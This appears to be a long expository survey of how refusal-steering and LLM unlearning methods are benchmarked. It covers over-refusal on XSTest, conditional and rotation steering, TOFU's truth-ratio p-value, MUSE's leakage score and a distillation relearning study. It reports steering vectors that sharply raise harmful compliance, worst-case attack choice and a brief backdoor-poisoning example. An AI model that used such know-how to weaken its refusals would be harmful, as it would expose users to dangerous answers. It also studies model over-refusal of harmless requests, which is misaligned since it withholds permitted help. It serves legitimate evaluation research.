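A model scores at the top of the scale if it refuses every harmful request, and even a useless model can do that. The table shows an invented test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The recovered share is based only on the harmful requests, with the untouched model as the floor.

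| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Recovered share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 60 | 5 | 0% | 155 of 200 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 of 200 |
| Selective method | 90 | 8 | 75% | 182 of 200 |

Counting correct decisions on both harmful and harmless requests identifies a model that refuses everything, but the score depends on how common harmful requests are. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the untouched model decides correctly 95% of the time and the selective method 92%, so the untouched model scores best. These percentages don't account for how many refused harmless requests are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer. Reporting the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately at least lets readers make that judgment.

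The choice of harmless requests matters too. Few models refuse to give a bread recipe, so a test made of everyday requests can miss over-refusal completely. XSTest, a widely used set, contains 250 safe requests that look dangerous on the surface, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse many of these requests.

Even with the right requests, the wrong scoring tool can miss over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used two tools to measure how often models refused harmless requests from XSTest. One was LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe, and the other searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. For a fine-tuned version of Gemma, the classifier gave an over-refusal rate of 0.0% and the phrase search gave 36.0%. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so the classifier correctly labels it safe and does not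 count it as over-refusal.

A safety prompt is a more practical reference, since a developer can write one in minutes. But its strength depends on the model's training. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, reports that a system prompt often fails to produce a refusal in models without strong safety training. Beating a safety prompt on such a model shows little, because the prompt may hardly have changed the model's behaviour.

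### Adding refusal with a vector

The simplest refusal vector is the difference in means between refusals and compliant answers. Adding it makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *OPIUM* (2026) measured both refusal rates on Qwen2.5-7B, using 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones that look risky.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Complied with harmful requests | Fully answered harmless requests |
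|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32.50% | 56.29% |
| Plain refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% |
| OPIUM's method | 27.50% | 61.32% |

The plain vector cut harmful compliance by 18 points and full answers to harmless requests by almost exactly as much. OPIUM's method, which adjusts the steering to protect harmless requests, answered more of those than the unsteered model did, but kept only 27% of the plain vector's safety gain. Measured against refusal of every harmful request, the plain vector closed 57% of the gap and OPIUM's method 15%. Ranking the two methods by full answers to harmless requests would reverse that order. On Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM's method recovered far fewer of those answers, raising the rate from 38.99% with the plain vector to 41.01%.

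The balance between the two rates changes with steering strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several refusal directions, some linked to safety and others to requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. At high strength, they all behaved almost identically because the model refused nearly everything. At moderate strength, the directions differed, and the gap between the two refusal rates showed how selective each one was.

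*PatchBench* (2026) uses this lack of selectivity by including a plain refusal vector as a control. The vector refuses many harmful requests but visibly worsens answers to harmless ones, so it is an example of a high refusal rate that nobody should want. The researchers chose the vector's strength to maximise refusal while limiting the loss of quality, which makes it a fairer control than a vector turned up until the model refuses everything.

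### Conditional steering and a fine-tuned reference

Conditional steering adds the refusal vector only when a request looks harmful, so that refusal of harmless requests doesn't rise too. It compares the request's activations with a stored "condition" vector and steers only if the similarity passes a threshold. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on seven models with 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Refusal of harmful requests rose on all seven, while refusal of harmless ones hardly changed. The same vector raised both refusal rates when it was applied without the condition.

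A plain refusal vector is a weak baseline for a selective method. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares its own method, a permanent edit to a small set of weights, with stronger baselines, including conditional steering and, in an appendix, a LoRA fine-tuned on refusals. The researchers first tune every method on separate harmful requests until all of them refuse a comparable share, then compare how often each one refuses harmless requests. This matching prevents a method from winning simply by refusing more of everything.

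The fine-tuned reference is probably weaker than it could be. Its LoRA was trained only on template refusals, without the harmless requests that developers normally mix in. If conditional steering refuses fewer harmless requests than this LoRA, that may only be because the LoRA's training data lacked them. A LoRA trained with harmless requests included would better test whether steering can replace fine-tuning.

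Conditional steering also depends on its detector. A harmful request that scores below the threshold gets no extra push toward refusal, however strong the vector is. The detector can also trigger when it shouldn't. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five steering methods, used the same kind of condition for vectors meant to reduce social bias. The bias questions resembled the everyday requests used for calibration so closely that the steering was often applied by mistake. A condition that works on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests may therefore do worse on XSTest, where harmful and harmless requests look alike.

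### Scores with no room left

Siu and colleagues define a method's effectiveness as the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the method closes, averaged over the data sets for each behaviour. This gives more credit for a gain on a model that already does well, where improvement is harder. But the share is unstable when the gap is small. If a model already refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests, refusing one more counts as 25% effectiveness.

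They did not benchmark methods that add refusal because their three models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so there was almost nothing to gain. Adding a refusal vector is also known to make models refuse everything, which was their other reason.

Both reasons depend on how the test is set up. Qwen2.5-7B is one of their three models, and in *OPIUM* it complied with 32.5% of plainly worded harmful requests from a different collection. The two studies also used different judges, which may explain part of the difference. In *OPIUM*, the model still answered many harmless requests in full when the plain vector was applied at the strength the researchers used. A benchmark with harder requests and a range of strengths could compare methods that add refusal.

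Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, ran into the same limit on one of their models. Their method turns an activation h instead of adding a vector to it:

h′ = h + B(Q − I)Bᵀh

The columns of B are a few directions at right angles to each other, Q rotates the part of the activation that lies along them, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. The rotation keeps the activation's length the same, whereas adding a strong vector can make it so long that the text breaks down. On a 7B model from DeepSeek, the method rotated 35 directions out of 3,584.

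The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that LlamaGuard-3 labelled unsafe, so lower is better. RDO is a single refusal vector found by training. The last row shows the better of two variants of the new method.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Falcon3-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-1.5B-EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Angular Steering | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
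| RDO | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Learned rotation | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The unsteered Qwen model already refused every harmful request, so no method could improve on it, and Bunin and colleagues call the comparison on that model "vacuous". The comparison can still reveal damage, as with Spherical Steering, which scored 0.43 because it broke the model's text and the classifier often labels broken text unsafe. The method also broke the DeepSeek model's text, but there the unsafe rate fell from 0.52 to 0.20, which would look like a solid improvement to anyone who didn't read the answers. Bunin and colleagues caught the damage by measuring how well the model predicted ordinary text, which it did far worse after steering.

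On DeepSeek, RDO scores 0.02 and the learned rotation scores 0.00, which leaves little room for improvement. The rotation clearly beats all its rivals only on Falcon, a base model. How much it improves there depends on the classifier used as judge. It closed 73% of the gap to zero with LlamaGuard-3 and 59% with Qwen3Guard.

A model that refused everything would also score 0.00. The researchers trained the rotation to leave answers to unrelated requests unchanged, which should prevent blanket refusal, and accuracy on science questions barely changed. The model could still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the researchers would need a test set such as XSTest to check for that.

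### Average users and the worst case

Steering can also change safety scores when it isn't aimed at refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then measured how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests. Depending on the trait, compliance rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50.

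Li and colleagues found that the effect depended on how closely each steering vector aligned with the model's refusal direction, and little on what the trait meant. The refusal direction is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Vectors lowered harmful compliance when they pointed along this direction and raised it when they pointed against it. In five of the six models, this alignment explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one type of attack.

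One of the vectors that lowered harmful compliance steered the model towards opposing LGBTQ rights. In the Qwen models, it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so much of the drop in harmful compliance probably came from a general tendency to refuse. A test made only of harmful requests would not show this, and the vector would look like a safety method.

In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried to remove the harmful side effect while keeping the intended effect. Their method learns a single direction and subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along it. Training rewards refusal of harmful requests, with the constraints that the steered behaviour must stay close to the original and refusals of harmless requests must not rise.

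They tested three steered traits under seven conditions, one with plain harmful requests and six with attacks. The table gives the average harmful compliance over all combinations of trait and condition, followed by the highest value for any single combination.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
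| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The steered Llama model complied with one in eight harmful requests on average, but with about half in its worst combination. Removing the known refusal direction repaired 15% of the average damage to Llama and none of the worst-case damage. An average gives every attack equal weight, but a determined user will choose the one that works. They can also try several attacks on the same request, so even the highest compliance rate for a single attack understates what they can achieve.

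The natural reference here is the unsteered model, because the question is how much steering damaged safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci's method repaired 184% of the average damage, leaving the steered model safer than the unsteered one. The repaired model still complied with 15.7% of harmful requests on average and 29.5% in the worst combination.

Li and Kasneci also tested refusal of harmful requests as the only goal by removing both constraints for one trait on Llama. Harmful compliance fell to 0.70 points below the unsteered model's level, compared with 1.57 points above it for the full method, an improvement of about two points. But refusals of harmless requests rose by 50.43 points, and the steered trait disappeared because the model declined to answer most questions about it.

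With the constraints in place, the method caused little over-refusal. Compared with the unsteered model, it raised refusals by at most 1.5 points on everyday requests and 3.2 points on XSTest (eight more refusals in 250 requests).

### The safety-tuned sibling as a ceiling

A safety-tuned version of a base model shows what a full training process achieved on that model. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no later training to follow instructions or refuse. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used safety-tuned versions to judge a method that doesn't change the base model's weights.

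The method works on next-token probabilities rather than activations, and changes them only where the base model is uncertain. There, a second network, the value model, estimates how good the answer will be with each likely next token. The method multiplies each token's probability by e^value and samples from the result.

Hu and colleagues scored answers to 100 harmful requests with two judges, Skywork and GPT-4o. Skywork is a network trained to predict human preferences, and GPT-4o gives marks from 1 to 10. The recovered share below uses the base model as the floor and the sibling as the ceiling.

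| Model | Judge | Base | Sibling | Steered base | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | −10.27 | 7.52 | 12.66 | 129% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-4o | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.17 | 209% |
| Qwen3-4B | Skywork | 3.67 | 17.92 | 15.45 | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.34 | 123% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −23.34 | 4.14 | 0.95 | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.33 | 51% |

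The smaller Qwen model beat its sibling with both judges, Llama fell short with both, and the result for Qwen3-4B depends on the judge. Neither judge consistently gave the method a higher share, since GPT-4o's figures were higher than the other judge's on the Qwen models and lower on Llama.

These GPT-4o scores reflect helpfulness and level of detail as well as refusal, so a sibling that declines in one sentence may score lower than a steered model that declines at length. Llama's base model often repeats itself or copies the request, so part of its sibling's lead comes from writing better. A method that only discouraged harmful answers could not close that part of the gap.

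A sibling that over-refuses is a poor ceiling, because a method then gets credit for copying its mistakes. The fine-tuned Gemma in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* refused 36.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, while the base model refused 0.4%. A steered base model that refused harmful requests as well as this sibling but rarely refused harmless ones would be clearly better, yet it would score only 100% of the ceiling on harmful requests. A second fine-tuned Gemma in the same study refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests, so a study that uses just one sibling should report how often it over-refuses.

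A sibling that complies with harmful requests under pressure sets too low a standard. Li and Kasneci's unsteered models were all instruction-trained, so each could serve as the sibling for its own base model. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B complied with 43.5% of harmful requests in its worst combination. A steered base model that matched it would recover 100% of the gap and still give a persistent user a harmful answer almost half the time.

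The sibling model remains a good reference for a developer who wants to know whether steering can replace further training of the base model. That comparison should include the resources each approach needs. Hu and colleagues trained their value models on about 117,000 answers, and in their main tests each value model was as large as the model it guided. Running both takes roughly twice the memory of running the sibling alone.

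## TOFU and MUSE: retraining without the data as the reference for unlearning

Unlearning is supposed to change what a model has learned, whereas training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the forget set. TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks from 2024, build this reference at small scale.

### From deletion requests to retraining

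The retraining standard grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine-learning researchers often take this to also cover models trained on the data, though that interpretation is still disputed. Deleting a whole model in response to one request would be extreme, because the model also learned from thousands of other people's data. Retraining without that person's records is less drastic, and it guarantees that those records have not affected the new model's weights, because they were not used to train it.

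The guarantee is expensive because a company would have to repeat its largest training run for each request or batch of requests, and requests can't always be batched. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example in *MUSE* of two requests that arrive 31 days apart when the law allows 30 days for each. The company has to deal with the first before the second arrives, so it can't batch them.

Unlearning methods that take less compute than retraining try to produce a model that behaves like the retrained one, so the retrained model is the natural reference. But a developer who had that model would simply use it. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) concludes that metrics which need a retrained model are impractical for real deployments. Researchers can still use these metrics in small experiments to learn which methods to trust when no retrained model is available.

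### TOFU's invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 200. An unlearning method must then remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). For the reference, they fine-tuned the same starting model on only the remaining authors. Because the authors are invented, the reference model's pretraining data cannot have included the ones left out.

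To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues look at how strongly each one prefers right answers to wrong ones. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer

TOFU's truth ratio is the average probability a model gives to wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to the right one. TOFU adjusts each probability for the answer's length and rewords the right answer so that the model gets no credit for memorised phrasing. If the right answer says that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might say romance. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones an average of 0.1 has a truth ratio of 0.25. A model that never read about the author should have no such clear preference.

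This gives one set of truth ratios for the unlearned model and another for the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them by finding the largest gap, D, between the two cumulative distributions. If 50% of the reference's ratios are below 0.7 and 70% of the unlearned model's are, the gap at that point is 0.2. When both models answer n questions, the p-value is approximately:

p = 2 · exp(−n · D²)

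Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. A value near 1 counts as good unlearning, and a value below 0.05 means the difference between the models is statistically significant.

### Reading the p-value

A p-value of 0.40 means that if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would appear 40% of the time. It does not mean that the models have a 40% chance of being the same or are 40% of the way to a match. The p-value also depends heavily on the number of questions, as the formula shows.

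| Forget set | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Largest gap that passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The same gap easily passes the test with 40 questions but fails it badly with 400. In Maini and colleagues' own check, before any unlearning, the Llama model had a p-value of about 0.0005 on the 1% set and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% set. Yet by the formula, the gap was larger on the 1% set, about 0.45 compared with 0.33. Forget quality therefore can't show whether removing two authors is easier than removing twenty.

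Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. With 40 questions, a true gap of 0.3 could easily produce an observed gap of 0.2, which is well within the passing range. To show that two models are close, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, then collect enough questions to rule out anything larger. The test is also more lenient than it looks because it assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, which tends to make their ratios more alike. And because it compares only the overall distributions, a model that retains facts about one author and gives distorted answers about another could match the reference on average.

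None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama got a p-value above 0.01 on the 1% set. Some reached high p-values on the larger sets, but only after the models had become useless. One model answered a question about an author's plans with a sentence that ended in "running running running". A model that produces gibberish can pass the test because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so TOFU pairs forget quality with a separate score for the knowledge the model retains.

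*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set. With 40 questions, that score corresponds to a gap of about 0.1. The same gap on 400 questions would give a p-value of about 0.04 and fail, so a score of 0.99 out of 1 makes the result look stronger than it is.

The score also depends on which wording of the right answer the test uses. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, unlearned 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget set's answers less probable. On a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, forget quality improved considerably, from −20.73 to −5.03, though this was still a fail. In the examples they print, the model still repeated the original answers word for word. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of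 the reworded ones, it fell to −31.05.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by no longer repeating the expected sentence but still revealing the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the new answer still contained the key detail.

Cho and colleagues' alternative doesn't depend on fixed answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and measure how much less probable the other model finds them:

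FADE = average of log(p_ref / p_unl) over the reference's answers + average of log(p_unl / p_ref) over the unlearned model's answers

The result is 0 if the models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning, so their recovered share is negative when the original model is the floor and the reference is the ceiling. This can happen because a model that never read about an author usually invents a fluent, plausible answer, while an unlearned model may refuse or produce nonsense.

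### How much retrained models differ

Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so two models retrained on the same data will not be identical. An unlearned model can reasonably differ from a retrained model as much as retrained models differ from each other. A stricter standard would require it to reproduce the random effects of a single training run.

TOFU gives a rough idea of this distance. Maini and colleagues trained reference models on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors and compared them in pairs, using only questions about authors neither model had seen. The p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. The lowest came from 40 questions and corresponds to a gap of about 0.15, which is larger than the gap corresponding to the 0.99 in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. Some of that 0.15 reflects the different training sets rather than chance.

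Cho and colleagues report the distance due to training randomness as a baseline in their FADE results, which is more useful than treating zero as the target. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of each model, which Maini and colleagues rule out for language models because it would take too much compute. But even three or four retrained copies would show whether a small difference between two unlearning methods is larger than the variation from training randomness.

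### MUSE and the privacy-leakage score

MUSE tests eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters, using real text from either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. One of its six criteria is whether an outsider can tell that the model was trained on the forget set. The test uses the probabilities the model assigns to the least likely tokens in a text, because these are usually higher for text from the training data.

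The score starts from an AUC. Here, this is the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means that the two kinds look alike. Near 0, the forget set is recognisably familiar. Near 1, it is suspiciously unfamiliar, which also gives away that somebody tampered with it. Lee and colleagues then compare the result with the retrained model's:

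privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

MUSE subtracts the retrained model's AUC because the forget set and the unseen text may differ for reasons unrelated to training. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47 and the untouched model's was almost 0, which gave the untouched model a leakage of −99.8%.

MUSE accepts leakage between −5% and 5%. If an unlearned model has an AUC of exactly 0.50, an attacker does no better than guessing, yet the model fails because its leakage is (0.50 − 0.47) / 0.47 = 6.4%. The 0.47 is the AUC of a single retrained model, and other retrained models may have slightly different AUCs. Lee and colleagues give confidence intervals for their memorisation and usefulness scores but not for leakage, so a result this close to the limit could be either a pass or a fail.

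The table shows the news results for gradient ascent and two variants. The text scores measure overlap with the correct wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Continues forgotten articles | Answers about forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Answers about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
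| With training on retained text | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| With a penalty for changing on retained text | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |

Plain gradient ascent came closer to zero leakage on the news articles than any other method, but only by destroying the model. Its recovered share on questions about the forgotten articles is 207%, because the retrained model scores 33.1, not 0. A model that never read an article can still guess some answers and partly match the wording of others. MUSE treats lower as better on both memorisation scores, even though only the retrained model's level shows what a model without the data would do. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out this inconsistency.

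Gradient ascent may also have done better with more careful tuning. Lee and colleagues checked the model after each pass through the data and stopped once its score on retained articles fell below the retrained model's. With plain gradient ascent, that score was already zero at the first check. If they had checked more often, they might have found a model that had forgotten something and still worked. The stopping rule also requires the retrained model, which someone using the method in practice wouldn't have.

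### What a small stand-in leaves out

TOFU and MUSE both make their "retrained" model by fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the retain set, rather than by training a language model from scratch. The result is an exact reference for undoing part of a fine-tuning run, which is a smaller task than removing something a model learned in pretraining.

The model learns TOFU's facts at the end of training, in five passes over short questions and answers. A fact from the main training may have appeared in many documents and affected how the model learned other things. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers know exactly which texts to remove, whereas a company would first have to find every copy, quotation and summary. A method could succeed on both benchmarks by reversing a recent, shallow change and still fail to remove knowledge the model learned earlier.

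TOFU also tests the original Llama model, before any fine-tuning on the authors, and reports a p-value of 0.165 on the 1% set. Throwing away the fine-tuning run would thus pass a test that all four unlearning methods failed, though it would also lose the 198 authors the model was supposed to keep. On the 5% and 10% sets the original model fails, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.003, even though it has never seen any of the authors. Unlike the original model, the reference learned the data set's style from the remaining authors. So forget quality measures resemblance to one particular reference model, and a low value doesn't always mean that a model retains the data it was meant to forget.

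### The 2024 critique

The small reference at least shows how a model should respond to questions that the benchmark's designers didn't think of. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. In their example the retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right.

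Unlearned models that did well on separate questions failed when one prompt asked about both a forgotten and a retained author. A model trained to say that it doesn't know refused both halves. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise questions about the forget set, let the whole prompt through and gave the forgotten author's name. Gradient ascent looked weaker on separate questions but declined less, scoring almost the same on retained authors in both settings. The ranking of methods therefore depended on assuming that people ask about only one kind of author at a time.

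Thaker and colleagues also nearly solved TOFU without changing the model's weights. They searched each question and answer for the names of forgotten authors and replaced any match with a refusal. This filter caught every question in the 1% and 5% sets and 99.7% in the 10% set, with no false positives. It would score almost perfectly on a metric that only measures whether the model reveals the answer. TOFU's truth ratio can't be used to score it, because the filter gives every answer that names the author a probability of zero. The retrained model wouldn't refuse these questions, so comparing its answers with the filtered model's would reveal the filter.

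The problem goes beyond TOFU. Of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues surveyed, 82% used separate questions about what the model should forget and what it should keep. TOFU remained in use after the critique, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models. Yoon and colleagues report that several later papers use TOFU without its retrained reference and count a method as successful when the model no longer reproduces the answer. A filter can pass that test, but the omitted comparison with the retrained model would detect it.

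### Testing the metrics themselves

To test 12 metrics, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, presented in different forms, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A metric is faithful if it gives the first group higher knowledge scores than the second. They also reworded TOFU's questions, because a model may have memorised the originals.

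They then checked whether each metric's verdict lasts. From about 400 unlearned models, they kept those that still worked and that the metric judged to have forgotten. They stored the weights of these models at lower precision, which adds no knowledge, and measured whether the score for knowledge went up. In a second test, they trained the models briefly on the forget set and compared how fast the score rose with how fast it rose in the retrained model:

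relearning robustness = rise in the retrained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, up to a maximum of 1

If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.5, the result is 0.4. The unlearned model learned the facts more than twice as fast as a model that had never been trained on them, so it probably still had much of the knowledge.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
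|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MUSE's familiarity attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, the best overall, measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly. The truth ratio was the best at detecting whether a model had trained on the facts, but models that passed it often relearned them quickly. MUSE's attack also distinguished well between models that had and hadn't trained on the facts, but its result often changed when the researchers merely stored the weights less precisely. Dorna and colleagues tested the truth ratio and the attack on their own, not TOFU's p-value or MUSE's leakage formula, which add a comparison with the retrained model.

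They also ranked eight unlearning methods, giving each one 27 tuning trials. They left privacy scores out of the tuning because computing them requires a retrained model. This is fairer than MUSE's stopping rule. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for forgetting, privacy and usefulness.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
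| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO came first largely because it forgot almost exactly as much as the retrained model. GradDiff forgot three times as much by this measure, and its privacy score fell sharply because the model no longer resembled one that had never seen the data. But forgetting more than the retrained model still raises the overall score. A method that scored 0.60 on forgetting, 0.60 on privacy and 0.99 on usefulness would get 0.69 overall and beat the retrained model, despite resembling it less than SimNPO does. Scoring forgetting by its distance from the retrained model's 0.31, in either direction, would fix this.

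### Removing data and removing an ability

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the retrained model is the standard. Their definition compares whole distributions, because both training and unlearning involve chance:

distance(models that the method produces, models retrained without the forget set) ≤ a stated tolerance

TOFU and MUSE use a model retrained without the data as the reference for unlearning, so a paper that claims to meet this standard should name its reference model and explain how it was made. If full retraining isn't feasible, the reference could be a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the model saw the data, as long as the paper says what the substitute fails to capture. The paper should then report how far the unlearned model is from this reference, including on abilities the model may have learned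 indirectly from the data.

Suppose a company trained a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission. Even if the model can no longer repeat those solutions, it may still be better at mathematics because of them. Unlearning should remove that improvement if the retrained model lacks it, but should keep the ability if the retrained model is just as good at mathematics, because the ability then came from elsewhere.

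That rule makes sense for a deletion request but conflicts with the usual safety goal. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, where random guessing would get 25%, and the developer wants to remove one paper on the subject. A model retrained without the paper still answers 68% correctly, because textbooks and other papers cover most of the same material.

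| Result after unlearning | Share of the gap to the retrained model | Share of the gap to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 68% correct | 100% | 4% |
| 30% correct | 2,000% | 89% |

The first result removes the paper's influence perfectly but makes the model hardly any safer. The second goes far beyond removing that influence, but it is much closer to what someone worried about biological weapons would want.

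Bogen and colleagues argue that these are different goals in general, and call them removal and suppression. Removal applies to particular items in the training data, and a developer can't list "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" as an item. A model can also infer things that no single training document contains. An image model might still produce something that looks like Spiderman even if a developer deleted every copyrighted image of him from the training data. Suppression acts on the model's outputs, but the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it. A person who asks a company to delete their data may not care about the model's outputs, so success at one goal is weak evidence of success at the other.

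A model retrained without the forget set can be the right reference for both privacy and safety. If an attacker plants examples that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, a model retrained without those examples should not have the fault. Retraining also comes closer to serving both goals when the forget set includes everything that teaches a dangerous subject, which is the idea behind filtering training data.

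Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model may be the wrong goal, since it may invent answers or still know the fact to be forgotten from another source. They reply that unlearning was never meant to rule these out, and that a developer who wants the model to stay silent is setting a policy and should test for compliance with it. This is sound as a definition of unlearning, but it means that the "gold standard" of unlearning research is often not a ceiling for safety, because a developer could match it exactly and still have a model with the dangerous ability.

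## Copying an oracle's answers: a 2025 relearning experiment

A model can match the outputs of an oracle, a model retrained without the removed knowledge, and still keep that knowledge in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training a model to copy an oracle's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they then gave both models some further training on the removed subject, the copy regained the ability much faster than the oracle acquired it.

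### Two settings, three models

The oracle is a model that never trained on the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues used models small enough that they could repeat the main training, so their experiment, unlike TOFU and MUSE, covers knowledge learned at that stage.

In the language setting, the original model has 100 million parameters and was trained on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The goal is to keep English and remove Korean, so the oracle has the same design but was trained only on English. The score is the loss on new text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well.

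The models in the arithmetic setting have 300 million parameters, and the goal is to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The problems are equations and short word problems with small whole numbers, and the original model solved about 87% of both kinds. For the oracle, the team replaced multiplication and division with more English text.

Lee and colleagues then made two copies of each oracle by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, here the oracle. One student, called the converted model, started as the original model and trained until its outputs matched the oracle's. The other, called the fresh copy, started from random weights and learned from the same outputs.

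### How closely the copies matched

The training objective was KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one set of probabilities, Q, is from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes of P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The oracle gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. It reaches zero when the student matches the oracle's 0.9 and 0.1.

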